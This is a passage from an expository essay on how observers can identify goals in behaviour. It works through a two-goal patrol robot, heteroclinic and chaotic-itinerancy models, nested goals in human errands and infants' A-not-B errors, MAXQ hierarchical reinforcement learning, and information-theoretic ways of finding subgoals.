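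A lag makes the cycle easier to start because the robot responds to urgencies from a moment ago and overshoots the midpoint. Reverdy and Koditschek ran four simulations with σ = 8, starting at the midpoint with unequal motivations.

| Gain K | Lag 1/λ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.9 | Settles at the midpoint with hardly any swing |
| 1.25 | 0.6 | Swings back and forth less and less, then settles at the midpoint |
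| 2.5 | 0.3 | Goes back and forth steadily, in an almost even wave |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | Goes back and forth steadily, with a less even wave in its motivations |

In the third run a gain of 2.5 is enough, less than a quarter of what the robot needs without a lag.

For small lags and high gains, the proof that a stable cycle exists depends on a conjecture supported by numerical evidence. At σ = 8, a small deviation from the loop shrinks to about 48% of its size with each round. Physical tests also suggest that the cycle is stable. A four-legged robot kept up its patrol indoors and on the grass of a Philadelphia park, although its outdoor loop was irregular, and the wheeled robot kept up its patrol among obstacles.

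### What a one-goal measure finds

Suppose an observer takes the right-hand location as the target and counts the robot as successful when it comes within 0.5 of that location. On the loop described above, the success rate is zero, because the robot never comes closer than about 0.67. If the observer widens the target to a radius of 0.8, the robot is inside it a little over a quarter of the time and leaves on every round. Even a robot placed on a₁ leaves, because the urgency of a₁ is then zero while that of a₂ is 2. So neither location is an attractor, and neither is the pair treated as a single target.

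A utility function that rewards being close to a₁ also does badly. The robot moves away from a₁ for half of each round, so MEG is close to zero, as it is for the mouse that is hungry half the time. Averaging the robot's positions to fit a single target is worse, because the average is the midpoint, which is the one place where the controller must not let the robot settle.

An observer can find an attractor only by including more than the robot's position in the state. The observer can't predict the next move from position alone, because the robot passes the midpoint in both directions. Once the state also includes the two motivations and the two urgencies, the loop is an attractor, and Reverdy and Koditschek's simulations suggest that its basin is large. By Flint's criteria, this is a robust optimizing system whose target is the loop.

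That answer has some merit, since Reverdy and Koditschek wanted a patrol and describe the robot's mission as visiting each place repeatedly in a set order. But the controller represents only two locations, their urgencies and the robot's motivation for each, not the loop. Both descriptions fit the robot's behavior as long as nobody interferes, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

### Moving, blocking and removing a location

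The robot goes back and forth, as do a tram on a short line and a jogger who runs between two lamp posts for exercise. The tram follows a stored route, while the jogger wants to run and uses the posts only to know where to turn.

Moving one of the locations distinguishes the robot from the tram. The tram stays on its old track, but the robot's loop shifts until it lies between the new pair of locations. The jogger might well adjust in the same way, so this test doesn't show whether the goal is the loop or its end points.

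The distance between the locations matters too, because halving it cuts every urgency to a quarter, which has the same effect as dividing the gain by four. With σ = 8, no lag and a gain of 20, the robot patrols at the original distance but gets stuck at half that distance, since the equivalent gain of 5 is below 10.9. An observer might conclude that the robot had lost interest in both places, but it would patrol again if the experimenter restored the original distance.

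Blocking a location can show whether the robot has to arrive before it moves on. A machine with a fixed list of instructions, such as "reach a₁, then go to a₂", would wait at a wall forever. The patrol robot's response depends on where the wall is, as one can work out for high gain and no lag:

- A wall close around a₁ changes nothing, because the robot turns back before it gets there.
- A wall a quarter of the way from the midpoint to a₁ stops the robot where a₂ is 2.8 times as urgent as a₁. That is above the threshold of two, so the robot gives up and goes back.
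- A wall a tenth of the way along stops it where a₂ is only 1.5 times as urgent. The robot arrives strongly set on a₁ and pushes against the wall indefinitely.

Someone who tested the robot with only the last wall would mistake it for the machine with the list. A wall that leaves a way round tests whether a robot depends on one path. The wheeled robot went round its obstacles and continued toward the beacons, so it did not depend on a particular path.

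The robot and the jogger respond differently to losing a location. If one post disappears, the jogger can turn at a tree instead. If the experimenter deletes the first task from the robot's controller, the equation for its position becomes dx/dt = m₂(a₂ − x), so its distance to a₂ can only shrink. The robot stops patrolling, and a₂ becomes an attractor. This is the best evidence that the robot has two goals that can each work alone, and that their competition produces the loop.

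The observer has to wait a while, because the robot's motivation falls as a₂ becomes less urgent. With a gain of 20 and no lag, m₂ falls to about one half at a distance of 0.22 and to 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, where the robot is barely moving.

An experimenter can also leave both locations in place and control the urgencies from outside. Reverdy and colleagues did this in two experiments, using a noisy signal that indicated one beacon or the other. The wheeled robot went to the indicated beacon and changed course when the signal changed. The signal defines the context independently, so an observer can score the robot against a separate target for each signal.

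Even then, the robot's behavior is hard to score while it is undecided. In 1,000 simulated runs with a very noisy signal, the robot started moving toward the midpoint between the two goals before it had settled on one. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time and took 165.6 units of time on average, whereas a conventional detector with about the same accuracy needed 405.5 just to classify the signal. Heading for the midpoint was a sensible way to save time, but anyone who didn't know about the signal would think the midpoint was the goal.

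### Lingering near unstable states

The patrol robot changes goals because approaching a goal makes it less urgent. In other models, a system changes goals because none of the states it visits is stable. *Transient Cognitive Dynamics, Metastability, and Decision Making* (Rabinovich, Huerta and colleagues, 2008) models sequences of brain states this way. The model is built from saddles, which are states that attract the system from some directions and repel it in others, much as a ball rolls down from a ridge to a mountain pass and then away into a valley.

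In a heteroclinic sequence, the way out of each saddle leads to the next. One of their models describes competing activities, and in simplified form it reads

dA_j/dt = A_j(s_j − Σᵢ ρ_ji A_i).

A_j is the strength of activity j, s_j is its tendency to grow, and ρ_ji is how strongly activity i suppresses it. The suppression has to be unequal. If feeding gives way to drinking, drinking to resting, and resting to feeding, then each activity dominates only temporarily. The system stays close to this sequence if paths draw together faster than they spread apart at every saddle.

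The model predicts that activities occur in a reproducible order. Rabinovich and colleagues simulated 20 activities from ten random starting points, and after a brief initial period the activities occurred in the same order and at the same intervals. In *Heteroclinic Contours in Neural Ensembles and the Winnerless Competition Principle*, Afraimovich, Rabinovich and Varona prove stability results for such sequences and give examples in which the order depends on the input but withstands noise.

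Noise mainly affects the timing. The average time the system spends near a saddle is about

(1/r) ln(1/η),

where r is the rate at which it moves away along the unstable direction and η is the size of the noise. With r = 1, noise of 0.001 gives a stay of 6.9 units and noise of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Mutual Emotion-Cognition Dynamics* (2009) accordingly describes the order as fixed and the noise as able to speed it up. Without noise, a closed sequence keeps slowing down. *Discrete time crystals and heteroclinic switching in actively mode-locked semiconductor lasers* (2026) reports a simulation of this in a laser that cycles between four states, where each round takes longer than the last and the cycle has no finite period.

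Too much noise also disrupts the order. Rabinovich and colleagues simulated a game in which each state has several possible exits and the system earns a reward for each new state it reaches within a fixed time. The reward was highest at an intermediate noise level, and the order was most reproducible at a slightly lower one.

A one-goal measure can mistake a saddle in a heteroclinic system for the final goal, because the system may stay near the saddle throughout a short observation. The measure doesn't make this error with the patrol robot. Reducing the noise would help distinguish the two mechanisms, because a heteroclinic system would then stay longer at each stop, while the patrol robot's loop has a finite period even without noise.

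### Wandering without a fixed order

Irregular sequences can arise without noise. Thompson and Reverdy gave each robot in a group two tasks: visiting its own location and meeting the other robots. In simulation, the robots kept separating and meeting in a complicated pattern that suggested a strange attractor, on which a system stays within bounds but never exactly repeats itself. Such a system could still count as robust under a measure based on attractors, but there would be no repeating loop to identify as the goal.

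Kunihiko Kaneko, Ichiro Tsuda and others have studied a related phenomenon called chaotic itinerancy, in which a system settles into an orderly state for a time, leaves it, moves chaotically, and then settles into another. The orderly states are called attractor ruins because they draw the system in but don't keep it there. *From Coupled Dynamical Systems to Biological Irreversibility* attributes the exits to chaotic instability within the system, so they can happen without noise.

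*Analysis of the Chaotic Itinerancy Phenomenon using Entropy and Clustering* (2025) describes the order of visits in chaotic itinerancy as inherently unpredictable, whereas a heteroclinic sequence would repeat the same order. Removing the noise should therefore leave the order irregular. The lengths of the stays also differ. In the model from *Chaotic itinerancy and power-law residence time distribution in stochastic dynamical system*, they follow a mixture of power laws, with many short stays and a few very long ones. The mice short of both food and water don't fit this pattern, because their runs of eating or drinking matched a constant chance of switching, which makes very long runs much rarer.

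Engineers can also build chaotic itinerancy into a chaotic system deliberately. In *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020) present a method for doing this, intended for robots that switch behaviour spontaneously.

Finding the ruins in data is difficult, partly because chaotic itinerancy has no rigorous definition. *Set-Oriented Approach to the Analysis of Chaotic Itinerancy* (2026) divides the state space into a grid and treats the grid as a weighted graph to locate the ruins. It then measures how disordered the motion is within each ruin and how easily the system leaves it. The method is appealing for finding several goals at once because it doesn't require choosing a target in advance.

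But a system may linger in places it isn't trying to reach. On the loop described earlier, the patrol robot moves most slowly where it turns around, a third of the way from the midpoint to each location. A search for places where it lingers would find those two turning points and miss the two locations, which the robot never visits.

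## Fetching a drink: goals nested inside goals

In most human errands, one goal serves another. A host opens the fridge to find a drink, and wants the drink to welcome a guest. The patrol robot's goals lack this structure, because it never visits one location in order to get to the other. In 2025 Barandiaran and Rama built a theory of purposive behaviour around nested goals, in which every goal below the top level is a means to a goal one level up. The top-level goal is to maintain the agent's whole network of habits, and the bottom level consists of tiny coordinated movements, such as a flick of the eyes.

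Two kinds of branch connect a goal to its subgoals. On an either/or branch, any one subgoal is enough. For example, the agent can get a glass from the kitchen cabinet or from a friend. On a both-needed branch, the agent must achieve every subgoal, as when getting a glass of ginger ale requires both a glass and some ginger ale.

### Ginger ale in a particular glass

In their main example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in her favourite highball glass. She looks in the fridge and then the pantry, finds none, and stops searching the house. She tries a shop, which doesn't have her brand, and then a café, which does. Back at the party, the glass isn't in the kitchen cabinet, but she finds it clean by the sink.

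When one way of reaching a goal fails, the agent tries it again or tries another at the same level. When all of them have failed, the goal has failed too, and the agent needs an alternative to it. So when she finds the pantry empty, she moves up a level, from choosing a cupboard to choosing between home and outside. If she had been unable to get the drink at the café either, she would have had to move up again and consider whether some other drink would do.

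A one-goal measure gives this evening a different score at each level.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching one place | Fridge, pantry, shop, café, cabinet, sink | 2 of 6 |
| Searching one area | Home, outside, kitchen | 2 of 3 |
| Getting one ingredient | Ginger ale, glass | 2 of 2 |
| Getting the drink | The whole errand | 1 of 1 |

Pooling the targets works on the either/or branches, where the fridge and the café are substitutes. It fails on a branch where she needs both the ale and the glass. If having either one counted as success, she would be finished in the café with a bottle of ale and no glass. She needs to reach the overlap of the two target sets, which is smaller than either. Even an either/or pool stops being correct once she has the ale, because reaching the fridge then achieves nothing.

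Some of her wants don't fit into the hierarchy of goals. She would like the drink cold but not too cold, and as soon as possible within reason, and she might settle for iced tea. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that a hierarchy simplifies such cases, and they leave the theory of competing constraints to future work.

### Starting, adjusting and ending

Barandiaran and Rama hold that behaviour is purposive only if a goal shapes it from start to finish. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note in the street did not walk there to find it, but she does bend down to pick it up. The goal can gradually come to guide something the agent was already doing, rather than setting off the movement all at once.

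While acting, the agent has to compensate for small disturbances, such as wind or loose stones, and find another route if the road is closed. These abilities are the persistence and plasticity of the older behavioural theory, with new names.

Their main addition is an account of what an agent does after it succeeds or fails. After a success, it has to move on to something that serves its other goals, and if it carries on with the same action, it may be acting compulsively. After a failure, it can repeat the action, adjust it as a darts player does, try a different strategy, or abandon the goal, which usually leaves some frustration or relief. Repetition can be goal-directed, as when someone knocks on a door several times, but a faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over is not pursuing anything.

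The most informative part of a record may therefore begin when the agent hits or misses the target, which is where a one-goal measure stops. Even a full record can mislead, though. In another of their examples, someone keeps swiping a bank card that fails to register, at first to pay and then to find out whether the card or the machine is at fault. Counting swipes won't reveal that the goal has changed, because the movement stays the same.

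Barandiaran and Rama point out that the categories also depend on the level of description. The trip to the café can be described narrowly as a new strategy after a failed search, or more broadly as an adjustment during one continuing search for ginger ale. An observer has to choose the level before she can say that anything has failed.

### Infants who search in the wrong place

Their test case is the A-not-B error, which Jean Piaget described in infants. In the standard task, as *Connecting the Dots* describes it, an infant faces a box with two wells, A and B. While the infant watches, an experimenter puts a toy into A, and after a short wait the infant takes it out. After a few such trials, the experimenter puts the toy into B instead, again in full view. Infants of eight to ten months typically reach for A again, but by about twelve months most reach for B.

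Suppose an infant gets six A trials and one B trial and reaches for A, on its left, every time. The goal of getting the toy fits six of the seven reaches, and the goal of reaching place A fits all seven, so a one-goal measure would identify A as the goal. Now suppose the experimenter moves the infant to the other side of the table before the B trial. Barandiaran and Rama report that infants moved this way keep reaching to the same side of their own body and find the toy. The toy goal now fits all seven reaches and the place goal fits six, while a habit of reaching left fits all seven in both versions.

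Barandiaran and Rama still hold that the infant wants the toy. If someone moves the A box while the infant is on the way to it, the infant changes course. Infants also look at the people around them more just after a wrong search, which suggests that the empty well surprised them. They would have no reason for surprise if they were only reaching left out of habit. On this reading, two attractors compete, with memory of earlier movements drawing the infant to A and short-term memory of the hiding drawing it to B, and the error is a failure to coordinate the two.

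Aerdker, Feng and Schöner (2022), in *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior*, describe how the competition could work. Each reach to A strengthens a lasting memory trace for that movement, while the cue for B fades during the delay before the infant is allowed to reach. In a simple case where the trace is half as strong as a fresh cue, the infant reaches to A once the delay exceeds the cue's half-life. Half-lives of three and five seconds would then match the delays that Barandiaran and Rama give for infants of eight and ten months. They add that the error vanishes again when the delay is very long, which this simple version doesn't explain.

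The amount of practice also matters. Aerdker and colleagues discuss experiments in which infants made no such errors after one A trial, made them after six, and were less likely to make them after eleven. They suggest that repeated reaching also builds up inhibition, so that the infant eventually tires of the movement.

Other evidence for two competing attractors is less certain. Barandiaran and Rama say that infants make no robust errors when the task measures where they look rather than where they reach, which would mean that infants can look in one place and reach in another. Ramos, Pereira and Baptista (2026), in *Executive functioning in the first 24 months*, found that comparisons of looking and reaching give conflicting results. Their review covers 56 procedures from 53 papers, with different delays and numbers of hiding places. They also note that researchers now commonly attribute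 the error to weak inhibition of a practised movement, an explanation that doesn't require nested goals.

It would help to know whether infants turn to B straight after finding A empty. If they did, they would be trying another means to the same end, as the theory predicts. Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find almost no published record of this, and rely on psychologists who told them that it sometimes happens.

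### Can an attractor fail, or be satisfied?

Barandiaran and Rama themselves raise two objections to simply equating goals with attractors. First, if wherever a system ends up is an attractor, and every attractor is a goal, then the system can never fail, and death is the main goal of every living thing. Second, a goal stops attracting once it is satisfied. Someone who has just finished a ginger ale is no longer drawn to the fridge by the wish for one.

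The first objection is slightly overstated, because a resting place need not be an attractor, as the ball balanced on top of its hump shows. The objection still holds, though, because a system can settle firmly in the wrong place without its behavior there showing that the place is wrong.

Their reply uses the image of a ball rolling on an elastic sheet. The ball bends the sheet as it moves, so the slopes that guide it keep changing. The sheet changes shape again when the agent achieves a goal. The goal is the whole field of tension rather than the spot where the ball stops. An error is a mismatch between parts of the behaviour that depend on each other, such as a hand opening to grasp a handle before the arm has reached it.

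They suggest heteroclinic sequences and chaotic itinerancy for the mathematics, but say a precise treatment is beyond the scope of their paper. In these models, a system is drawn to a state only temporarily. But in the models' basic form, the system would leave an empty fridge as readily as a full one, so nothing in them corresponds to satisfaction.

In *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition*, Sabinasz, Richter and Schöner (2023) describe a neural model of movement that uses a mechanism called the condition of satisfaction. An active intention produces a prediction of its intended outcome. A second group of model neurons compares that prediction with sensory input and switches the intention off when the two match.

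Knips, Zibner and colleagues (2017), in *A Neural Dynamic Architecture for Reaching and Grasping*, give the equation for a single on-off unit, which they use to control a robot arm:

τ du/dt = −u + h + s + wσ(u).

Here u is the unit's activation, h is its negative resting level, and s is its input. The function σ(u) jumps from about 0 to about 1 as u rises through zero, so the term with w makes an active unit excite itself. The constant τ sets how fast u changes.

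With h = −1.5 and w = 1, values chosen for easy arithmetic, an input of 2 raises u to 1.5 and turns the intention on. If the input then falls to 1, u settles at 0.5 and the intention stays on. When the satisfaction signal subtracts 1 from the input, the "on" state disappears and u drops to −1.5. When the signal ends, the input returns to 1 as before, but u rises only to −0.5, so the intention stays off. This answers the second objection with an explicit attractor that vanishes when the goal is met.

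The mechanism also allows for error, because an agent can come to rest without succeeding. *Developing Dynamic Field Theory Architectures for Embodied Cognitive Systems with cedar* gives the example of a robot arm that reaches for a target on a table. The reach ends when its pointer's position matches the target's. If the arm jammed halfway, it would stop without a match, and the intention would remain on.

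Giving up is harder to model with these equations. *Autonomous Sequence Generation for a Neural Dynamic Robot* describes a robot that works through a learned sequence of colours and turns to the next colour only after acting successfully on the current one. With only that rule, it would search forever for a missing object. The partygoer's move from the pantry to the café requires something more, such as a limit on search time.

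The reply also uses "attractor" more broadly than usual. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a musician who trains for years in the hope of playing at a concert hall that no longer exists. The hall guides her behaviour, but she cannot move toward playing there as a ball moves toward the bottom of a hollow, because that state cannot be reached. She would score zero on a measure that counts arrivals. To recognise her goal, an observer has to know what she would accept as success, and the arm's satisfaction signal likewise depends on a stored prediction. In both cases, success is defined by something other than where the system comes to rest.

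Barandiaran and Rama would deny that the robot arm has purposes of its own, because its designers set the standard for success and failure has no consequences for the machine. This is a reasonable way to distinguish organisms from tools, but it doesn't give an observer anything to measure.

### A taxi with a stack of tasks

Computer scientists have worked out nested goals in more detail in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to carry out a task made of subtasks. One method is MAXQ, from around 2000, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the forerunners of current systems. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) explains it with a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The taxi has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drop him off at another, or occasionally at the same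 one.

The whole task calls two subtasks, Get and Put, and each of these calls Navigate, which drives to a given marked square. A subtask has three parts:

- a rule that decides when it ends
- a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use
- a pseudo-reward for each way it can end, typically 0 if the ending achieves the subgoal and a negative number otherwise

Ending a subtask is therefore defined separately from succeeding at it. For example, a search of the fridge ends when the searcher has looked inside, but finding it empty earns a negative pseudo-reward. This answers the error objection within the program, but only because a programmer has specified which endings count as good.

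To run such a program, the computer keeps a stack, a list of the subtasks in progress. While the taxi drives to its passenger, the stack holds, from bottom to top, the whole task, Get, and Navigate with the passenger's square as its destination. When a subtask ends, the computer removes it from the top of the stack. Dietterich calls the policy non-Markovian because the next move depends on the stack as well as the state of the world.

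On an ordinary trip the stack would go unnoticed, because the state already records whether the passenger is aboard. But suppose he gets out halfway, at another marked square. The subtask on top of the stack is to reach the destination, and the program checks only whether the taxi has arrived, so the empty taxi drives on. A second taxi that starts fresh from the same square, with the passenger waiting in the same place, goes back to fetch him.

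Sticking to a subtask is a design choice. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, contrasts this "call-and-return" execution with agents that reconsider at every step. Dietterich's experiments showed that his agents could do better by reconsidering. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish how commitment harms an agent's performance when it acts from how it harms its learning, and give conditions under which deciding again at each step is optimal. An agent that reconsiders may have the same subgoals in its design but not need a stack to choose its next move.

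MAXQ also divides the taxi's score among its subtasks. The value of starting a subtask is the reward earned while it runs plus the reward for completing the larger task afterwards. Each action subtracts one point and a delivery adds 20. If the passenger is four moves away and his destination is five moves further on, Get is worth −5 (four moves and a pickup) and completing the trip is worth 14 (20 minus five moves and a putdown), for a total of 9. A taxi that fetches well but delivers badly loses points only in the second part, so the split shows which subtask is weak.

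A single measure for the whole task would miss this nesting. While the taxi is on its way to pick up the passenger, the passenger's destination doesn't affect the best route, so those moves give no evidence about where the trip is meant to end. Doing every subtask well also doesn't guarantee a good overall score. For example, a robot told to leave a room by either of two doors will take the nearer one, even if the other is much closer to where it has to go next.

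Dietterich's method requires the programmer to supply the hierarchy of subtasks. Someone who has only a record of the taxi's movements must find the subtasks another way, for instance by looking for places where the agent needs new information about its goal.

### A corridor with five cells

An invented example shows how little of this structure may be visible from outside. A corridor has five cells, with a fridge in cell 1 and a pantry in cell 5. An agent starts in cell 3, walks left to the fridge, finds nothing, walks right to the pantry and stays there. Its positions are 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

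The agent leaves each of cells 2 and 3 once to the left and once to the right, so no rule based on position alone describes what it does. The best such rule gives each direction a probability of one half in those two cells. The agent makes five free choices, since in cell 1 it can only turn round. Predicting all five perfectly would gain 3.47 nats over random guessing, but a rule based on position gains at most 0.69 nats, all of it in cell 4.

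With one bit of memory, m, the agent's steps follow a rule again. While m is 0, the agent steps left. When it finds the fridge empty, it sets m to 1 and then steps right until it reaches cell 5, where it stays. The bit serves the same purpose as MAXQ's stack, and the on-off unit in the robot arm could store it.

The enlarged state has ten combinations of position and memory, all of which lead to the only attractor, cell 5 with m = 1. By Flint's definition, the agent is a robust optimizing system with the pantry as its target, and this description omits the fridge. Looking for places where the agent lingers doesn't identify the fridge either, because the agent passes through cell 1 once and through cell 2 twice.

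If the fridge stays empty and the experimenter can only move the agent, she can detect the subgoal only by moving it before it has checked the fridge. If she puts it in cell 4 before then, it walks three cells to the fridge, even though the pantry is next door. If she puts it there afterwards, it goes straight to the pantry. The agent makes six moves in a run, and m is still 0 before only two of them. An experimenter who interrupts before a randomly chosen move will therefore see the detour in a third of her trials. If she scores final positions, the agent gets a perfect score. If she scores the first step after the interruption, it looks like an agent that seeks the pantry but goes the wrong way a third of the time. Sorting the trials by whether the agent had already visited cell 1 removes these apparent errors.

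The same test rules out an agent that only counts its steps, taking two to the left and then four to the right. If we move this agent from cell 2 to cell 4 after its first step, it takes one more step left to cell 3, then turns round and never reaches the fridge.

The one-bit rule firmly commits the agent to checking the fridge first. If the agent starts in the pantry (cell 5) before it has checked the fridge, it walks to the fridge and back, eight steps in total. An agent that reconsiders at every step would look round the pantry first and take the drink if there was one, as Barandiaran and Rama's either/or branch would suggest.

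The experimenter has to put a drink in the fridge to find out what the agent wants from it, because none of these displacements shows that. An agent on a fixed round will check the fridge, in cell 1, and carry on to the pantry, while one looking for a drink will stop at the fridge, making cell 1 an attractor after all.

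## Navigators with limited information: finding subgoals

Dietterich's taxi works from a list of subtasks that a programmer wrote. Without such a list, one can look for subgoals in the places where an agent has to consult its goal before choosing a move. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, start from the fact that processing information takes energy. A resting blowfly uses 10% of its energy on its retina, and a person uses about 20% on the brain. They therefore assume that organisms limit how much information they process, including information about their own current goal.

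A messenger crosses a hall to a door. Behind the door, a passage leads left to an office and right to a workshop, and her errand is equally likely to take her to either. She doesn't need to remember her errand until she reaches the fork.

### How much a move depends on the goal

The entropy of an action A measures how uncertain it is:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing and 1 bit if it is equally likely to do either of two things. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for somebody who already knows a third quantity. Here the known quantity is the agent's state s, and the other two are its goal G and its action A:

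I(G; A | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | G, s).

The first term on the right is an observer's uncertainty about the agent's next move when she knows where the agent is but not its goal. The second is her remaining uncertainty once she learns the goal.

In the hall, the messenger walks toward the door on either errand, so both terms and the goal information are 0 bits. At the fork, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the goal information is 1 bit. If she took the wrong turning one time in ten, the second term would be 0.47 bits and the goal information would be 0.53 bits.

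Relevant goal information is the least goal information with which an agent can achieve a given level of reward. Van Dijk and colleagues calculate it by finding the policy that minimises

I(G; A | S) − β × (expected reward).

I(G; A | S) is the information that actions carry about the goal, averaged over all states, and β sets how much reward matters compared with this information. As β grows, the agent's policy approaches the one that depends least on the goal among the best policies. If going north first suits every goal and going east first suits only some, this agent goes north. It commits to a particular goal late, and an onlooker also learns its goal late.

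A high value doesn't always mark a turning point. If the messenger starts in the left-hand passage with a random errand, she either walks on or turns back, and that choice again takes 1 bit. But if she walked there from the fork, she already used that bit when she turned left. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of the goal information at a step is new, given the agent's earlier actions. On the messenger's route, the new information is 1 bit at the fork and 0 everywhere else.

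They say an agent achieves a subgoal when new information about its goal begins to guide its actions. A bee flying out to feed needs to know only which patch it is heading for, and has to choose among the food sources when it gets there. A one-goal measure that takes the office as the target would give the messenger a 50% success rate, even though she never makes a mistake.

### Six rooms

Van Dijk and colleagues tried this on a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. The agent moves north, east, south or west, and its goal is equally likely to be any cell in the rooms. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving, and each step of delay reduces that reward by a tenth. With half the goal information the best policy needs, the agent could still earn close to 90% of the maximum.

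Under the best policy, the total goal information was highest in central cells, where the goal could lie in any direction. It was lower beside walls, which rule out some moves. It was also often lower in a doorway than in the neighboring cells, because only two moves are useful in a doorway. It had local peaks in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, where routes to different doors cross.

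The map of new information was more selective, with the largest changes at doorways and corners. The agent could need almost the same total information in two cells, but much more new information in the one in front of a doorway. Outside a room, the agent has to know whether its goal is inside. Once it has entered, it instead has to know where in the room the goal is.

In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, Van Dijk and Polani (2011) defined subgoals as the states where new information about the goal comes in. They used these subgoals to automatically build a hierarchical policy made of options, which are small policies that an agent follows for several steps at a time. With this method, a programmer doesn't have to list the subtasks, but someone still has to supply the goals.

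The need to economise on information doesn't by itself give an agent much reason to divide up its task. In the earlier paper *Hierarchical Behaviours*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv studied an agent with one fixed goal and measured how much it had to know about its position. An undivided policy needed 1.27 bits per move. They then split each decision between an upper layer, which picked one of two options, and a lower layer, which picked the move. The upper layer needed 0.83 bits and the lower 0.98. The most information any one part needed therefore fell by almost a quarter, but the total rose to 1.81 bits. When they minimised the total alone, the upper layer used no information about the agent's position, so the hierarchy had in effect disappeared.

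The result was better in a smaller grid of two rooms, where the agent kept to each option for two moves. It needed an average of 0.97 bits per move, compared with 1.03 for an undivided policy, and no single part needed more than 0.97. Subgoals may therefore help an agent that can keep to an option or whose parts each have limited capacity, but the reduction here was small.

### When a detour is cheaper

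The messenger takes the shortest route however much attention it demands. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022), in *A space of goals*, let an agent walk further in order to think less. They give each journey a cost, which they call free energy:

F = N + D/β.

N is the expected number of steps and D is the decision information in bits. The parameter β sets the weight of a bit relative to a step. At β = 100, a bit counts as much as a hundredth of a step, and at β = 0.01 it counts as much as 100 steps.

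Every step adds to D the average of

log₂ [π(a | s) / p̂(a)],

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in the current cell, and p̂(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall on its way to this goal. An agent that behaves the same way in every cell pays nothing. An agent pays most for moves it rarely makes. In one example on a grid of 5 by 5 cells, the last step down to the goal from the cell above cost 1.35 bits, while the last step up from the cell below cost 3.22, because few journeys to that goal involve moving up.

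The information an agent needs can also depend on its direction of travel. On the same grid, the journey between a corner and the centre takes four steps either way, but it requires 5.42 bits towards the centre and only 1.42 bits towards the corner. The agent can reach the corner from anywhere by repeating two kinds of move in any order, because the walls stop it from going too far. Reaching the centre requires different moves from each side. When Archer and colleagues gave more weight to information, the corners of a larger grid therefore moved closer together on their map, which combined steps and information, although the corners are the cells farthest apart in steps.

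Hill-walkers use the same idea in poor visibility. To find a hut beside a fence that runs from east to west, a walker aims east of the hut. When she reaches the fence, she knows to turn west, and she follows it to the hut. Mountaineers call aiming to one side "aiming off" and following the fence "handrailing".

Suppose the fence is 2 kilometres away and the walker's error is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres to either side. If she aims at the hut, she reaches the fence 50 metres from it on average but doesn't know which way to turn. If she guesses wrong, she has to walk 100 metres before she can be sure, then turn back and walk to the hut. Her average walk along the fence is 150 metres. If she aims 100 metres east of the hut, she gains one bit of information, because she always knows whether to turn left or right. She then walks 100 metres along the fence on average, and the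 slanting approach adds less than 3 metres.

### Splitting a route into legs

To find such waypoints, Archer and colleagues searched every sequence of three, four or five cells on a 7 by 7 grid, where the agent can also move diagonally. They compared the cost of the whole journey under one policy with the total cost of its legs, each under its own policy. If the two are nearly equal, the agent can visit the waypoints at almost no extra cost. It has to treat them as subgoals, because it might not pass through them if it followed the single policy.

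When using information added little to the cost (β = 100), the agent could travel between two corners on the same side by way of a cell diagonally next to the destination, and the cost differed from that of the direct route by only 0.05%. When using information added a lot, some detours had a lower cost than the direct route. At β = 0.07, this was true of two journeys to a cell diagonally next to the centre. One needed at least three steps directly and seven by way of a corner, but the detour lowered the cost by about 19%. The other needed at least four steps directly and eight by way of a corner, and the detour lowered the cost by about 20%.

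The largest reduction in total cost came at β = 0.01, on a journey from the top left corner to the cell immediately to its right. Information is weighted so heavily at this β that the agent uses nearly the same mixture of moves everywhere, mostly left and diagonally up to the right. In the corner, both of these moves run into a wall. The agent steps right with a probability of only about 0.016, so it needs about 60 attempts on average, and the total cost is 73.9. If it has a separate policy for first stepping diagonally into the grid, it can then reach the goal by making its two usual moves in either order. This lowers the total cost to 10.9, a reduction of 85%.

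With ordinary distances, adding a stop never makes a journey shorter. These savings are possible because the calculation leaves out the cost of switching policies. As policies become more random, their paths begin to overlap, so the agent may enter the same cell on either leg. It then can't tell from its position which policy to follow and has to remember, like the agent in the corridor that had to know whether it had checked the fridge. Archer and colleagues prove that splitting a route can't lower its cost if the legs never overlap in this way. The savings of 19%, 20% and 85% therefore all depend on memory that the calculation doesn't count.

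They suggest adding a switching cost that builds up with every decision, but leave it to future work. This cost could be large, since at β = 0.01 remembering one bit once would count as much as 100 steps, while the split saves only 63. They also had not tested the theory on people. They propose an experiment in which volunteers navigate a virtual maze and then estimate the distances between places, which would show whether destinations that take little information to reach seem closer.

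### Subgoals of the agent or of the building

Relevant goal information depends on a list of goals and probabilities that the analyst chooses. Throughout the table, the messenger would take the same route on any given errand, and only the analyst's list changes.

| Errands the analyst considers | Goal information in the hall | Goal information at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Office or workshop, equally likely | 0 bits | 1 bit |
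| Office 90%, workshop 10% | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Office only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Office, workshop or front desk at the hall entrance, equally likely | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |

If only the office is on the list, there is no subgoal at the fork. If the front desk is added, the messenger also has to consult her errand in the hall, because one time in three she should turn back. An analyst can justify using a particular row if she knows how often each errand occurs. If she assumes equal probabilities because she doesn't know the frequencies, the subgoals she finds may reflect her ignorance.

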